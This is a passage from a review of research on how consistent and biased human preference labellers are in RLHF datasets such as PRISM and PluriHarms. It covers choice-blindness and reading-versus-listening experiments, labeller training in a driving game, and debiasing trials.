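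By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. However, many were not repeats. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, which is what PRISM asked them to do.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure appears to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. PRISM contains 42,306 comparisons between different models' answers to the same opening prompt, so most of that pool probably consists of such comparisons. If so, the 56.4% mostly reflects people liking some answers better than others.

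### Forty-four repeated ratings

The strictest test in PRISM required the same prompt, response and model. It found 44 inconsistent pairs, with scores that differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. For example, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

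These cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, and acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. They also don't report how many identical repeats people scored alike. They classified cases partly by whether they thought a stable preference was plausible, and they thought it implausible for greetings, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes.

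The layout of PRISM suggests other explanations. Up to four models answer the opening prompt, so contrast might lead a participant to score a greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones, even if their view of the greeting hadn't changed. From the second turn on, participants rate two responses from one model, and the two can be identical. Some of the 44 cases involve mid-conversation remarks that few people would type twice, such as thanks for "very helpful advice", so those ratings were probably made on the same screen and are weak evidence of stability or instability over time. Some participants may have scored identical responses differently because they thought one had to win.

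### Seven pairs of harm ratings

The PluriHarms analysis has a different problem, which is that two prompts with similar embeddings may be variants written to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 variants of each seed prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two per seed.

The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent and four different in substance, for example because one prompt asked about younger children or requested more graphic detail. By the definitions in their appendix, people rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 observations. These judgements are sensible, but they make up 44% of the 240 observations counted as "inconsistent".

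The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 16.7% of the 281 observations, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average for first prompt | Average for second prompt | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

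Only the reactor pair shows a large shift in one direction. The average ratings of its two versions differ by 14.9 points, which is hard to attribute to chance with 91 people. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. Changes in the ratings of the app prompts went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Averaging over enough labellers would remove that inconsistency, but not the shift in the reactor pair.

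Even the equivalent pairs differ in more than wording. One app prompt includes the phrase "without exploiting them", while the other includes a request for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar statement of good intent as a real difference in a pair about self-injury. The two questions about Goldman Sachs are about different facts, and their ratings look consistent mainly because almost everyone considers both questions harmless. Without that pair, the share of ratings more than 30 points apart rises to 23%.

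Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that equivalence is a matter of interpretation, that seven pairs are few and that only one researcher judged them. They also report that their results hold with thresholds of 10 or 20 points, although changing the threshold wouldn't make mismatched pairs equivalent. In a small follow-up survey of 15 people, about 13% (only two people) rated equivalent content at least 15 points apart. This figure is hard to reconcile with the survey's other results, which imply that the average ratings for one pair differed by about 26 points.

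### Filtering out inconsistent labellers

Removing inconsistent labellers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency across prompts on the same theme, not across repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each labeller, the researchers then divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random sets of her own ratings. A low ratio means that she rated prompts on the same theme alike.

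This ratio can penalise careful labellers. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about privacy, ranging from harmless to dangerous. A careful labeller rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another reacts to the topic and rates them all 80. The second labeller has the lower ratio and so looks more consistent.

Strict labellers can also look consistent because the scale stops at 100. For example, eleven prompts might have harm levels of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with the top five sharing a theme. A labeller who gives exactly those ratings has a ratio of 0.23 for the theme, while one who adds 30 points to each, up to the limit of 100, has a ratio of 0.03. Ghafouri and colleagues compare each labeller with her own ratings to control for how she uses the scale. This works if she uses a narrower range throughout, but not if the limit compresses only her ratings of the most harmful prompts.

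The ceiling may therefore explain part of Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that inconsistent labellers were more lenient. The ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating, and the more consistent half of labellers gave ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half this gap, or about 6.6 points, although they describe the full gap as the shift caused by filtering.

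The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In simulations with five labellers per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent labellers corresponds to the first case, which is 11.3% of prompts. The two cases add up to 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the effects of two opposite filters. PluriHarms also deliberately contains many borderline prompts, whose majority labels flip easily. The result shows that the choice of labellers matters for such prompts, but not that the labels left after filtering are more accurate. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether the filter would improve a reward model.

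They also respond to the objection that labellers were careless. They report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though people who pass an attention check can still lose concentration later. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough, because a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. This distinction is reasonable, but a single changed score rarely shows which of the two occurred.

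### Choices swapped in secret

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer, rather than asking them the same question twice. The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which an experimenter switches the face a person chose for another. People often don't notice the switch and go on to explain why they chose the new one.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After half of the pairs, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected. Participants didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

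One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". But most people did not adopt the swapped response so completely:

| What the written reason referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
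| The response shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

"Unnoticed" means that the participant didn't explicitly object in the written reason. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. AI models did most of the coding, which is easy for explicit objections such as "this is not the answer I selected" but harder when the task is to decide which response a short reason refers to.

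The experiment is a strong reason not to rely on labellers to catch errors in their own records. If faulty software stored the rejected response as the chosen one, labellers using a review page like Wu's would probably miss most of the mistakes, even if they had to give a written reason. They might catch more if the page showed both responses with the recorded choice highlighted. Wu points out that professional labelling platforms often keep both responses visible.

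This doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary, since participants made them with both responses in front of them, before the swap. A teacher might forget which of two essays she marked higher even though she read both carefully. The reasons that referred to the original response suggest that at least some participants remembered what they had liked about it. Testing whether the choices were stable would have required showing participants the same pairs again later, which Wu leaves to future research. The swaps also changed only what participants saw after choosing, so they don't directly measure how many ordinary labels are wrong. In separate experiments on reward models, Wu corrupted the labels on purpose.

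### The same responses read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and randomly assigned participants to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. The researchers balanced which response came first. The analysis included 94 people, with about nine ratings per response in each group.

Readers and listeners gave the same response the higher average rating for 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. A standard increase in length also raised ratings less among listeners (3.5 points) than among readers (4.9), perhaps because listeners can't see how long a response is or skim it.

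The 53% comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't measure how often individuals change their minds. Noise would also cause some disagreement between two groups with identical tastes. For example, if the groups' average score differences had a correlation of 0.5, the winners would match about 67% of the time. The study had no second group of readers to measure how much disagreement noise alone would cause. However, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, speech still shifted preferences in different directions on different prompts. Disagreement was greatest on the 40 prompts that made sense only after reading the previous turn, where the winner changed 68% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text, so listeners may have connected it less closely with the spoken responses.

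Both groups rated the second response higher, by an estimated 2.6 points. Balancing the order kept this from favouring either response overall, but readers and listeners still chose different winners. A developer who trains a voice assistant on preferences from text could therefore have labels that are perfectly balanced for order but don't match what listeners prefer.

Broukhim and colleagues note that balancing the order can also make labellers appear to disagree more. Some of this disagreement is real, because position pushes people who see opposite orders in opposite directions. But agreement on the recorded choices in their study was near zero partly because A meant the response presented first, so two people who preferred the same response after seeing opposite orders were recorded as disagreeing. A project that shuffles responses should convert the choices back to the underlying responses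 before calculating agreement.

### Auditing the labeller's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that labellers under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings at once and delay practical advice. They propose checking for this influence, which repeats could easily miss because a labeller under the same strain both times may give the same answer twice. In one of their illustrations, strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes a validating response 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives the validating response a reward advantage of 0.12.

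Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires labellers' work histories, which companies keep private. They instead plan a pilot that looks for the expected style in responses to 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. A positive result wouldn't implicate human labellers, because an AI model supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3.

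A company with the records could run a more direct test by showing labellers some pairs twice, once after neutral items and once after distressing ones. It would randomise the order so that memory and practice did not always favour the same condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest controlled comparisons between neutral and stressful conditions, but warn that these need ethical review because they could harm people with past trauma.

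### What to do when answers change

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this basic check adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are usually enough to distinguish a labeller who chooses at random from one who repeats 80% of her choices, but not to distinguish 80% from 70%. For important datasets, they also suggest giving some labellers, chosen at random, a differently worded version of an item. This can reveal an effect of wording that shuffling the responses doesn't remove.

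Researchers who find such an effect have to decide which wording they should have used, and may then need to collect the labels again. Discarding every pair on which a labeller changed her mind would exaggerate the gaps between responses, as it does when the sides are swapped, and would keep any bias that affected both judgements equally. Averaging the 80 and 65 that the two reactor prompts received might also give the wrong answer, because the right figure may not be halfway between them.

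## Experiments that trained labellers or reworded the question

Repeated judgements show how easily labels change, but not whether a developer can improve them. Testing for improvement requires a trained group, an untrained group and a standard for comparing their labels. That standard is hard to find for chatbot responses because nobody has an independent record of what labellers really want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by using a simple driving game in which they set the value of everything.

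### A game with known values

The player steers a vehicle across a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. The player loses 1 point for each move onto ordinary road and 2 for each move onto brick. A coin adds 1 point, a roadblock subtracts 1, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. Participants learned these values by playing on practice maps, then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

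Because everyone had learned the same values, the researchers could check each label against those values. They could also train a reward function on the labels alone and see whether a vehicle that followed it would drive well.

A short path shows only part of a journey, so people can sensibly judge it in more than one way. Partial return is the number of points collected along the path. Regret is the number of points lost compared with the best possible driving from the same start. Suppose the destination is four moves away and the only route to it crosses three cells of brick. Path A goes three cells along ordinary road in the opposite direction, and path B crosses the brick.

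| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points along the path (partial return) | −3 | −6 |
| Most points the vehicle can still earn afterwards | 41 | 50 |
| Best possible final total | 38 | 44 |
| Regret | 6 | 0 |

Someone who judges by partial return prefers A, and someone who judges by regret prefers B. Either quantity can serve as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Using the points without rescaling, the formula gives A a 95% chance of being chosen under partial return and a 0.2% chance under regret.

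Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return. If a labeller judges by regret and picks B, such an algorithm will tend to underestimate the cost of brick. One solution is to use a formula that better describes how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people choose the way the algorithm assumes.

They point out that the two rules hardly differ in most current training of language models, which treats each response as a single decision. The choice of rule would matter more for long conversations. For example, one assistant asks what the user's budget is before recommending a laptop, and another recommends one straight away. If the labeller sees only the first two turns, the second assistant has delivered more, but asking about the budget may have been the better decision.

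### Training people to follow a rule

The table shows how often people's labels agreed with the rule each experiment was meant to promote. The control groups had no special training, display or wording.

| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant numbers beside each path | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
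| Trained people in the same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment, which had 39 to 43 people per group, the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their labels shifted strongly towards agreeing with them. A real project couldn't do this, because it would need to know the rewards that the labels are meant to reveal. The experiment still shows how much a displayed number can influence a choice.

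The groups in that experiment also judged different mixes of pairs. One path ended the game early in 46% of the partial-return group's pairs but only 21% of the control group's, and such pairs may be easier to judge. The difference in mix can't explain the whole effect. Even if the control group had followed the rule on every early-ending pair, giving it the partial-return group's mix would have raised its agreement from 48.6% to only about 65%.

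The training experiment was closer to what a labelling project could do. The researchers recruited ten people per group through Prolific, and each labelled 50 pairs. The two rules had plain names in the training, "score so far" for partial return and "biggest possible final score" for regret. Trainees calculated the quantity for several paths and received feedback. They then labelled six practice pairs without guidance, studied a worked example and labelled six more pairs with feedback. Finally, the researchers told them how not to choose (for instance, not to pick a path because it might score well later) and gave them six more pairs with feedback.

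Agreement with partial return rose by 22 percentage points and agreement with regret by 7, and the researchers report both gains as statistically significant. However, the trained and control groups also answered different questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups answered a question about the rule itself, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" That question has a correct answer, and people may have followed the rule simply because the researchers asked them to apply it. The control group had also learned what "score so far" meant, so the researchers could have separated the effect of the training from that of the wording by asking an untrained group the new question.

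The gain for regret is also less certain than the published p-value makes it look. That p-value, for the difference in agreement, is 0.0025, but recalculating it from the percentages and the number of labels gives about 0.02. Both figures treat several hundred labels as independent, although they came from only ten people per group. If some people followed the rule even slightly more than others (a correlation of 0.05 between two labels by the same person), the standard errors would nearly double. The partial-return gain would still be almost four standard errors from zero, but the regret gain would be little more than one.

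Some of the regret group's gain may have come from understanding the game better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed people who failed a comprehension test or who preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This excluded nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group. The researchers argue that people learned the rule from training, not just the game, because labels from a group that only understood the game better would have fitted both rules best. The partial-return group's results support this, since its labels fitted partial return best and regret worst. But the regret group's labels fitted both rules better than the control group's did.

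### Carrying the rule to a new game

A developer can't train labellers on the exact values it wants to learn from them, so a rule it teaches is useful only if labellers can apply it to unfamiliar material. In a further experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then labelled paths in a second game, where a spaceship travelled to Earth past asteroids and space junk. Each move lost more points than in the delivery game, and the worst outcome lost 100 points.

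Partial return carried over well, with 86% agreement in the trained group and 60% in the control group. Regret did not carry over at all. The researchers suspect that learning two games and a demanding rule tired people out. The regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did, but still fairly easy. Their average ratings were 2.4 and 1.2, respectively, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

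The regret group was also less confident that it could work out the required quantity, rating its ability at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. This may be the better explanation. To apply partial return, people only had to add up three moves, but to apply regret they had to find the best route from the end of each path in a game they had just learned. Training also had less room to improve results, since untrained people already followed regret 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that future training could build on this intuition instead of teaching the calculation.

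Labelling guidelines can have the same problem. Labellers may find a guideline with six differently weighted criteria easy to follow on the practice items but too laborious on an unfamiliar prompt. A vendor that tests trainees only on the kind of items they have practised would miss this.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes far less effort than training labellers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed the same pairs to three untrained groups of nine people and asked each group a different question. The control question was again "Which path do you prefer?" The second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to get people to judge by partial return, and the third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to get them to judge by regret.

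The first alternative raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points. The effect was significant in the researchers' tests, though the same doubt about whether the labels were independent applies. The second made almost no difference, perhaps because people who choose the path they "prefer" are already thinking about good decisions.

The researchers also tried rewording the question in a version of the game where entering a tunnel carried the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Because of this randomness, entering a tunnel can be the right choice even if the vehicle comes out somewhere bad. Labellers who follow a third rule, change in expected return, judge a path by how things turned out, including where the vehicle ended up. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage labellers to use this rule.

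Ten people answered each version. Agreement with the third rule was 69.4%, compared with 67.8% in the control group. The question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither difference was significant. However, on a measure that accounts for how strongly each rule favours one path, the "start with" question significantly shifted labels towards regret, which it was not meant to promote.

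Only one of the four rewordings had a significant effect in the intended direction. The researchers had chosen the two questions for the original game by a ranked vote among themselves, and expert opinion evidently did not predict the effects of wording well. A developer who wants to change the question on a form would do better to test several versions on a small random share of labellers first.

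### When better-fitting labels gave a worse reward

Making labels fit a formula is meant to help researchers learn a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by learning reward functions from batches of labels and counting how often the resulting vehicle drove almost perfectly. In most of the experiments, the changed groups did better than the controls, although the researchers judged this from graphs rather than a statistical test.

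In the one clear exception, people trained in partial return gave labels that fitted that rule much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from those labels under the same rule did worse.

The likely reason is that one path ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs they judged. Suppose we add 10 points to the value of every move. Any two three-move paths both gain 30 points, so the difference between them stays the same and the formula predicts the same labels. But a move on ordinary road now earns 9 points instead of losing 1, so the vehicle does best by driving around forever and never arriving. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule out this mistake, however faithfully people follow the rule.

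To check this explanation, the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and labelled them by the rule. Rewards learned under partial return then produced near-perfect driving more often for every group, so the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem.

Labels from people trained to judge by regret worked well even when the algorithm assumed they judged by partial return. The researchers think this may be because someone who judges by regret has already considered what comes after the path. The learned reward would then directly indicate which move is best, so the algorithm's wrong assumption would do little harm.

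The mismatch was reversed in the new game. Training labellers in regret did not make their labels fit regret any better, but the rewards learned from those labels still improved. This improvement is hard to attribute to labellers following the rule, and with ten people per group, it may reflect chance differences between the groups.

For a project that trains labellers, agreement with the guidelines is therefore only an intermediate measure. A labeller could apply a guideline perfectly to prompts that never reveal the mistake the developer most needs to correct.

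The experiments also provide little evidence about anchoring or position bias. Every group in the training and rewording experiments saw the pairs, and the two paths within each pair, in random order, so the effects of training and wording were additional to any effect of shuffling. But the experiments measured how well choices conformed to a rule, and a group can conform better overall while still favouring the left-hand path when two paths are closely matched. Testing for this would require comparing how often trained and untrained people chose the left-hand path. Experiments with language would be harder because nobody can teach labellers the true value of a response beforehand.

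### Earlier training with text

An older experiment did use text, and its task had a correct answer. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether a person or a machine had written a passage. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. People had written half of them, and GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is now long out of date, had written the other half.

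Untrained people were right 49.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The researchers then tried three short kinds of training, each on new participants:

- Instructions told people to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- Examples gave people three practice passages, with the correct answer and an explanation after each guess.
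- Comparisons used the same practice passages, but set each beside a human or machine passage that began with the same prompt.

Each training was tested on 130 people for each type of text, and each person judged five passages. The last two columns of the table average the published figures for the three types of text.

| Training | Correct | Guessed "human" | Answered "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
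| None | 50% | 64.6% | 50.3% |
| Instructions | 52% | 62.7% | 49.2% |
| Examples | 55% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| Comparisons | 53% | 52.2% | 53.5% |

Only the examples significantly improved overall accuracy, and the gain was not significant for any single type of text. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Agreement between people stayed close to chance.

The column of "human" guesses is more relevant to bias. Half of the passages came from people, but untrained participants guessed "human" about 15 percentage points more often than that. Training with comparisons cut this excess to 2 points, and training with examples cut it to 6. The training therefore reduced a bias, but it barely helped people tell the passages apart. It had mainly taught them that machines write well, so they guessed "machine" more often for both human and machine passages.

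Training against position bias could have the same result. Labellers who are told that people favour the left-hand response may start choosing the right-hand one more often, until the totals are even, without reading either response more carefully. Equal totals would then look like success, so a project would need some pairs with a known better response to find out whether judgements had improved.

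Training with examples also made people more confident. They answered "definitely" 14 points more often, while their accuracy rose by only 5 points. If a preference-data project gives more weight to "much better" than to "slightly better", training could increase the weight of labels that are still mostly guesses.

The written explanations suggest that people at least changed what they looked at. In samples of 150 comments, references to content rose from 25% to 50%, and references to form, such as spelling and tone, fell from 47% to 33%. Clark and colleagues recommend training with examples for this reason, but they consider short tasks with little training unsuitable for judging modern text. Longer training might do more, though Bing's trained judges still graded pages differently at different hours.

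Other researchers have studied bias from labellers' own opinions. An early workshop paper by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, compared crowdworkers' opinions on particular topics with their labels. Their 2019 paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, found that workers labelling statements as neutral or opinionated were more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. It also tested reminders about this bias.

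A reminder can change labels without removing the bias. Suppose 60% of the people who agree with a slanted statement call it neutral, compared with 40% of those who disagree. After a reminder, the figures fall to 45% and 30%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 15, but both groups have also become stricter, so the overall share drops from 50% to 37.5% if the groups are equally large. A team that tested only people who agreed with the statement would see a 15-point drop and overestimate how much bias the reminder had removed. To measure the effect properly, the team would need to know the labellers' opinions and include people on both sides.

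### How training examples become anchors

Examples were the most effective part of Clark and colleagues' training and were central to the training in the delivery game, but they can also create a new bias. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions to test language models. The instructions for each dataset included a few sample questions. The researchers identified the most common phrasing in the samples, then searched for it in the workers' questions.

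On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions shared the same pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions workers wrote. One dataset was meant to test whether models understand how long events last. All three of its sample questions began with "how long", and 88% of the workers' questions in the test set used that phrasing. Few used "what is the duration of" or "for how much time", although these test the same understanding.

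A shared pattern doesn't prove that the workers copied it, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. The researchers therefore ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students in language technology wrote questions from instructions with and without samples. With samples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without. In a second task, 32% of the questions began with "What is the name" when the instructions had samples, compared with 8% when they didn't. Ten students are too few for precise figures, but the results suggest that even people who know the field copy samples.

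People who write questions have more opportunity to copy from examples than people who choose between two responses. A labeller who can only pick A or B can't reuse a phrase, but she might still pick up a preference for some feature that the examples share. Suppose a course has 20 practice pairs, and the longer response is correct in 15 of them. A trainee who learns only "longer is better" will get 75% right, and the feedback will reinforce that shortcut. If she passes the qualification test, she will apply it to every pair she labels. Others who learned the same shortcut from the course will make the same errors, so averaging their labels will not remove them.

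The solution is to balance the practice pairs as carefully as the positions on the screen. The longer response should be correct in half of the pairs, and so should the response on the left, the more heavily formatted one and the more cautious one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a version of this in the delivery game. To teach the rules, they included practice pairs in which partial return and regret favoured different paths, so that nobody could pass by following the wrong rule.

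As another remedy, Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied training examples and showing each labeller a different random sample. If one labeller sees mostly long winning responses and another mostly short ones, their biases will partly cancel out, as they do when each labeller gets a separate shuffle. Random samples don't help if the whole pool favours long responses. They also make labellers' standards less uniform, which is a disadvantage when the training is meant to make those standards uniform.

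Adding more examples of the same kind may not help either. In five of the datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples, and the researchers note that these datasets had relatively many examples. But those datasets also differed in other ways.

Parmar and colleagues also measured how far copying can inflate test scores. They trained small language models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and questions that didn't. The smaller version of one model averaged 56 out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 42 on the others, while the larger version averaged 55 and 50. When the training data included all the questions, the gap shrank to about 4 points for the smaller version and 1 point for the larger. A reward model's test score could be inflated in the same way if the labellers who supplied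 its training and test labels took the same course, because the model could learn a shortcut from the training labels that also matched the test labels.

### Whose preferences remain after training

If training worked perfectly and every labeller applied the developer's guidelines in the same way, it would be unclear whose preferences the labels recorded. In the delivery game study, the researchers asked trainees after labelling how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2, near the middle of the scale, for partial return. The trainees who learned partial return had still followed it on three-quarters of the pairs.

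Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their methods as changing how people express their preferences, not the preferences. This is true almost by definition in the game, because the researchers assigned the points. With real responses, the distinction is less clear. If Ana thinks doctors should be judged by their decisions rather than by how their patients fared, that belief is part of what she values, and training her to judge by results would remove it from her labels.

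*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether such training is acceptable depends on why the developer wants people's judgements. Labellers can have three roles. As an extension of the developer, they apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge. As a source of evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, about the facts or about what a community thinks. As an authority, they settle a question because of whom they represent, somewhat like a legislature. The first three columns of this table follow Coyne, and the last adds what each role implies for training labellers towards the developer's answers.

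| Role | What the labels are for | Example | Training towards the developer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Applying the developer's standards | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Appropriate |
| Evidence about facts | Finding out what is true | Is this medication dose correct? | Appropriate if the answers are right |
| Evidence about opinion | Finding out what a community thinks | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Spoils the evidence |
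| Authority | Letting representatives decide | Should the assistant take a stance on a controversial election? | Removes the independence that gives the decision its force |

The objection that training replaces people's preferences doesn't apply to extension, where that is the purpose. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT. Its developers at OpenAI wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and preferred labeller candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. It would be fair to complain that these labellers didn't express their own views only if OpenAI claimed that they did.

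On factual questions, the developer may be wrong. Training labellers on an incorrect dose, for example, makes them all repeat the error, and their agreement makes it harder to notice. A developer can guard against this by using answers from an independent source and leaving some labellers untrained to see whether they disagree.

The objection is strongest when labels are meant to record community opinion or to carry authority. Coyne advises against checking such labels by whether they agree with each other or with an answer key, because people really do disagree. He argues that a project cannot treat labellers as an authority if it chooses them for their agreement, calibrates them with worked examples or overrules them when they deviate.

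However, few labelling projects could claim that authority anyway. In Coyne's account, a single labeller has none, and a group has it only if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Labellers whom a vendor picks by test score don't meet the first condition, whether or not they are then trained. The objection is therefore more a reason to avoid presenting their labels as the public's judgement than a reason to stop training them. Coyne warns that a developer who presents labels this way may appear to pass on responsibility that it has kept.

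Teaching labellers how to judge also differs from teaching them what to conclude. Asking them to read both responses to the end, or warning them that people tend to favour one side of the screen, doesn't tell them which response to prefer. This kind of training suits all the roles, including authority, because nobody wants a political question settled by the layout of a form. Advice about length is harder to classify. "Don't reward padding" sounds like advice on method, but some people want fuller answers, and a labeller who follows the advice too strictly will no longer record that preference.

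The wording of a question can also determine the role a labeller takes. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the developer's view, "Would most people find this offensive?" asks what other people think, and "Should the system be able to produce this?" asks the labeller to decide. Two labellers given different questions could judge the same response differently without either being biased, so the differences wouldn't be framing effects in the strict sense. InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" didn't specify a role. Coyne suspects that such instructions produce a mixture of answers to different questions, which may partly explain why labellers often disagree. He calls for experiments on how instructions change the way people approach the task.

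A single chatbot response can raise several of these questions. A reply about a sleeping pill gives a dose, has a tone and may include a remark that some readers find patronising. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on each aspect, from different labellers if necessary, with different rules for choosing and instructing them. The developer could then train labellers thoroughly on doses but give them no training on what is patronising. It would still have to decide how much each aspect counts towards the final reward, and Coyne notes that it would again have to choose whose judgement to use for that decision.

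## Trials of bias training and rater training outside AI

Few researchers have trained people who judge AI outputs and then compared their biases with those of an untrained group. But psychologists have spent decades trying to teach people to avoid anchoring and other biases, and personnel researchers have compared ways of training managers to rate their staff. Unlike labelling projects, these trials often have a correct answer or a score that experts agreed on beforehand.

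### A single session of training

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) note in *Debiasing Decisions* that early attempts to train people out of biases had little success. They tested two cheap training formats that could be used with any number of people. One was a 30-minute video that described each bias, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid it. The other was a computer game of about an hour in which players investigated a mystery and made decisions that invited bias. After each level, the game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

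Each of the two experiments covered three biases. In the first, 243 people completed the training, and in the second, 238 did. Participants were randomly assigned to play the game or watch the video. Everyone took a test of the three biases before the training, another immediately afterwards, and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The table shows how far bias fell from the first test, as an effect size (Cohen's d), where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

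| Bias | Game, same day | Game, weeks later | Video, same day | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Favouring evidence for what one already believes (confirmation bias) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
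| Assuming that others think and feel as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Judging probability by resemblance to a typical case | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

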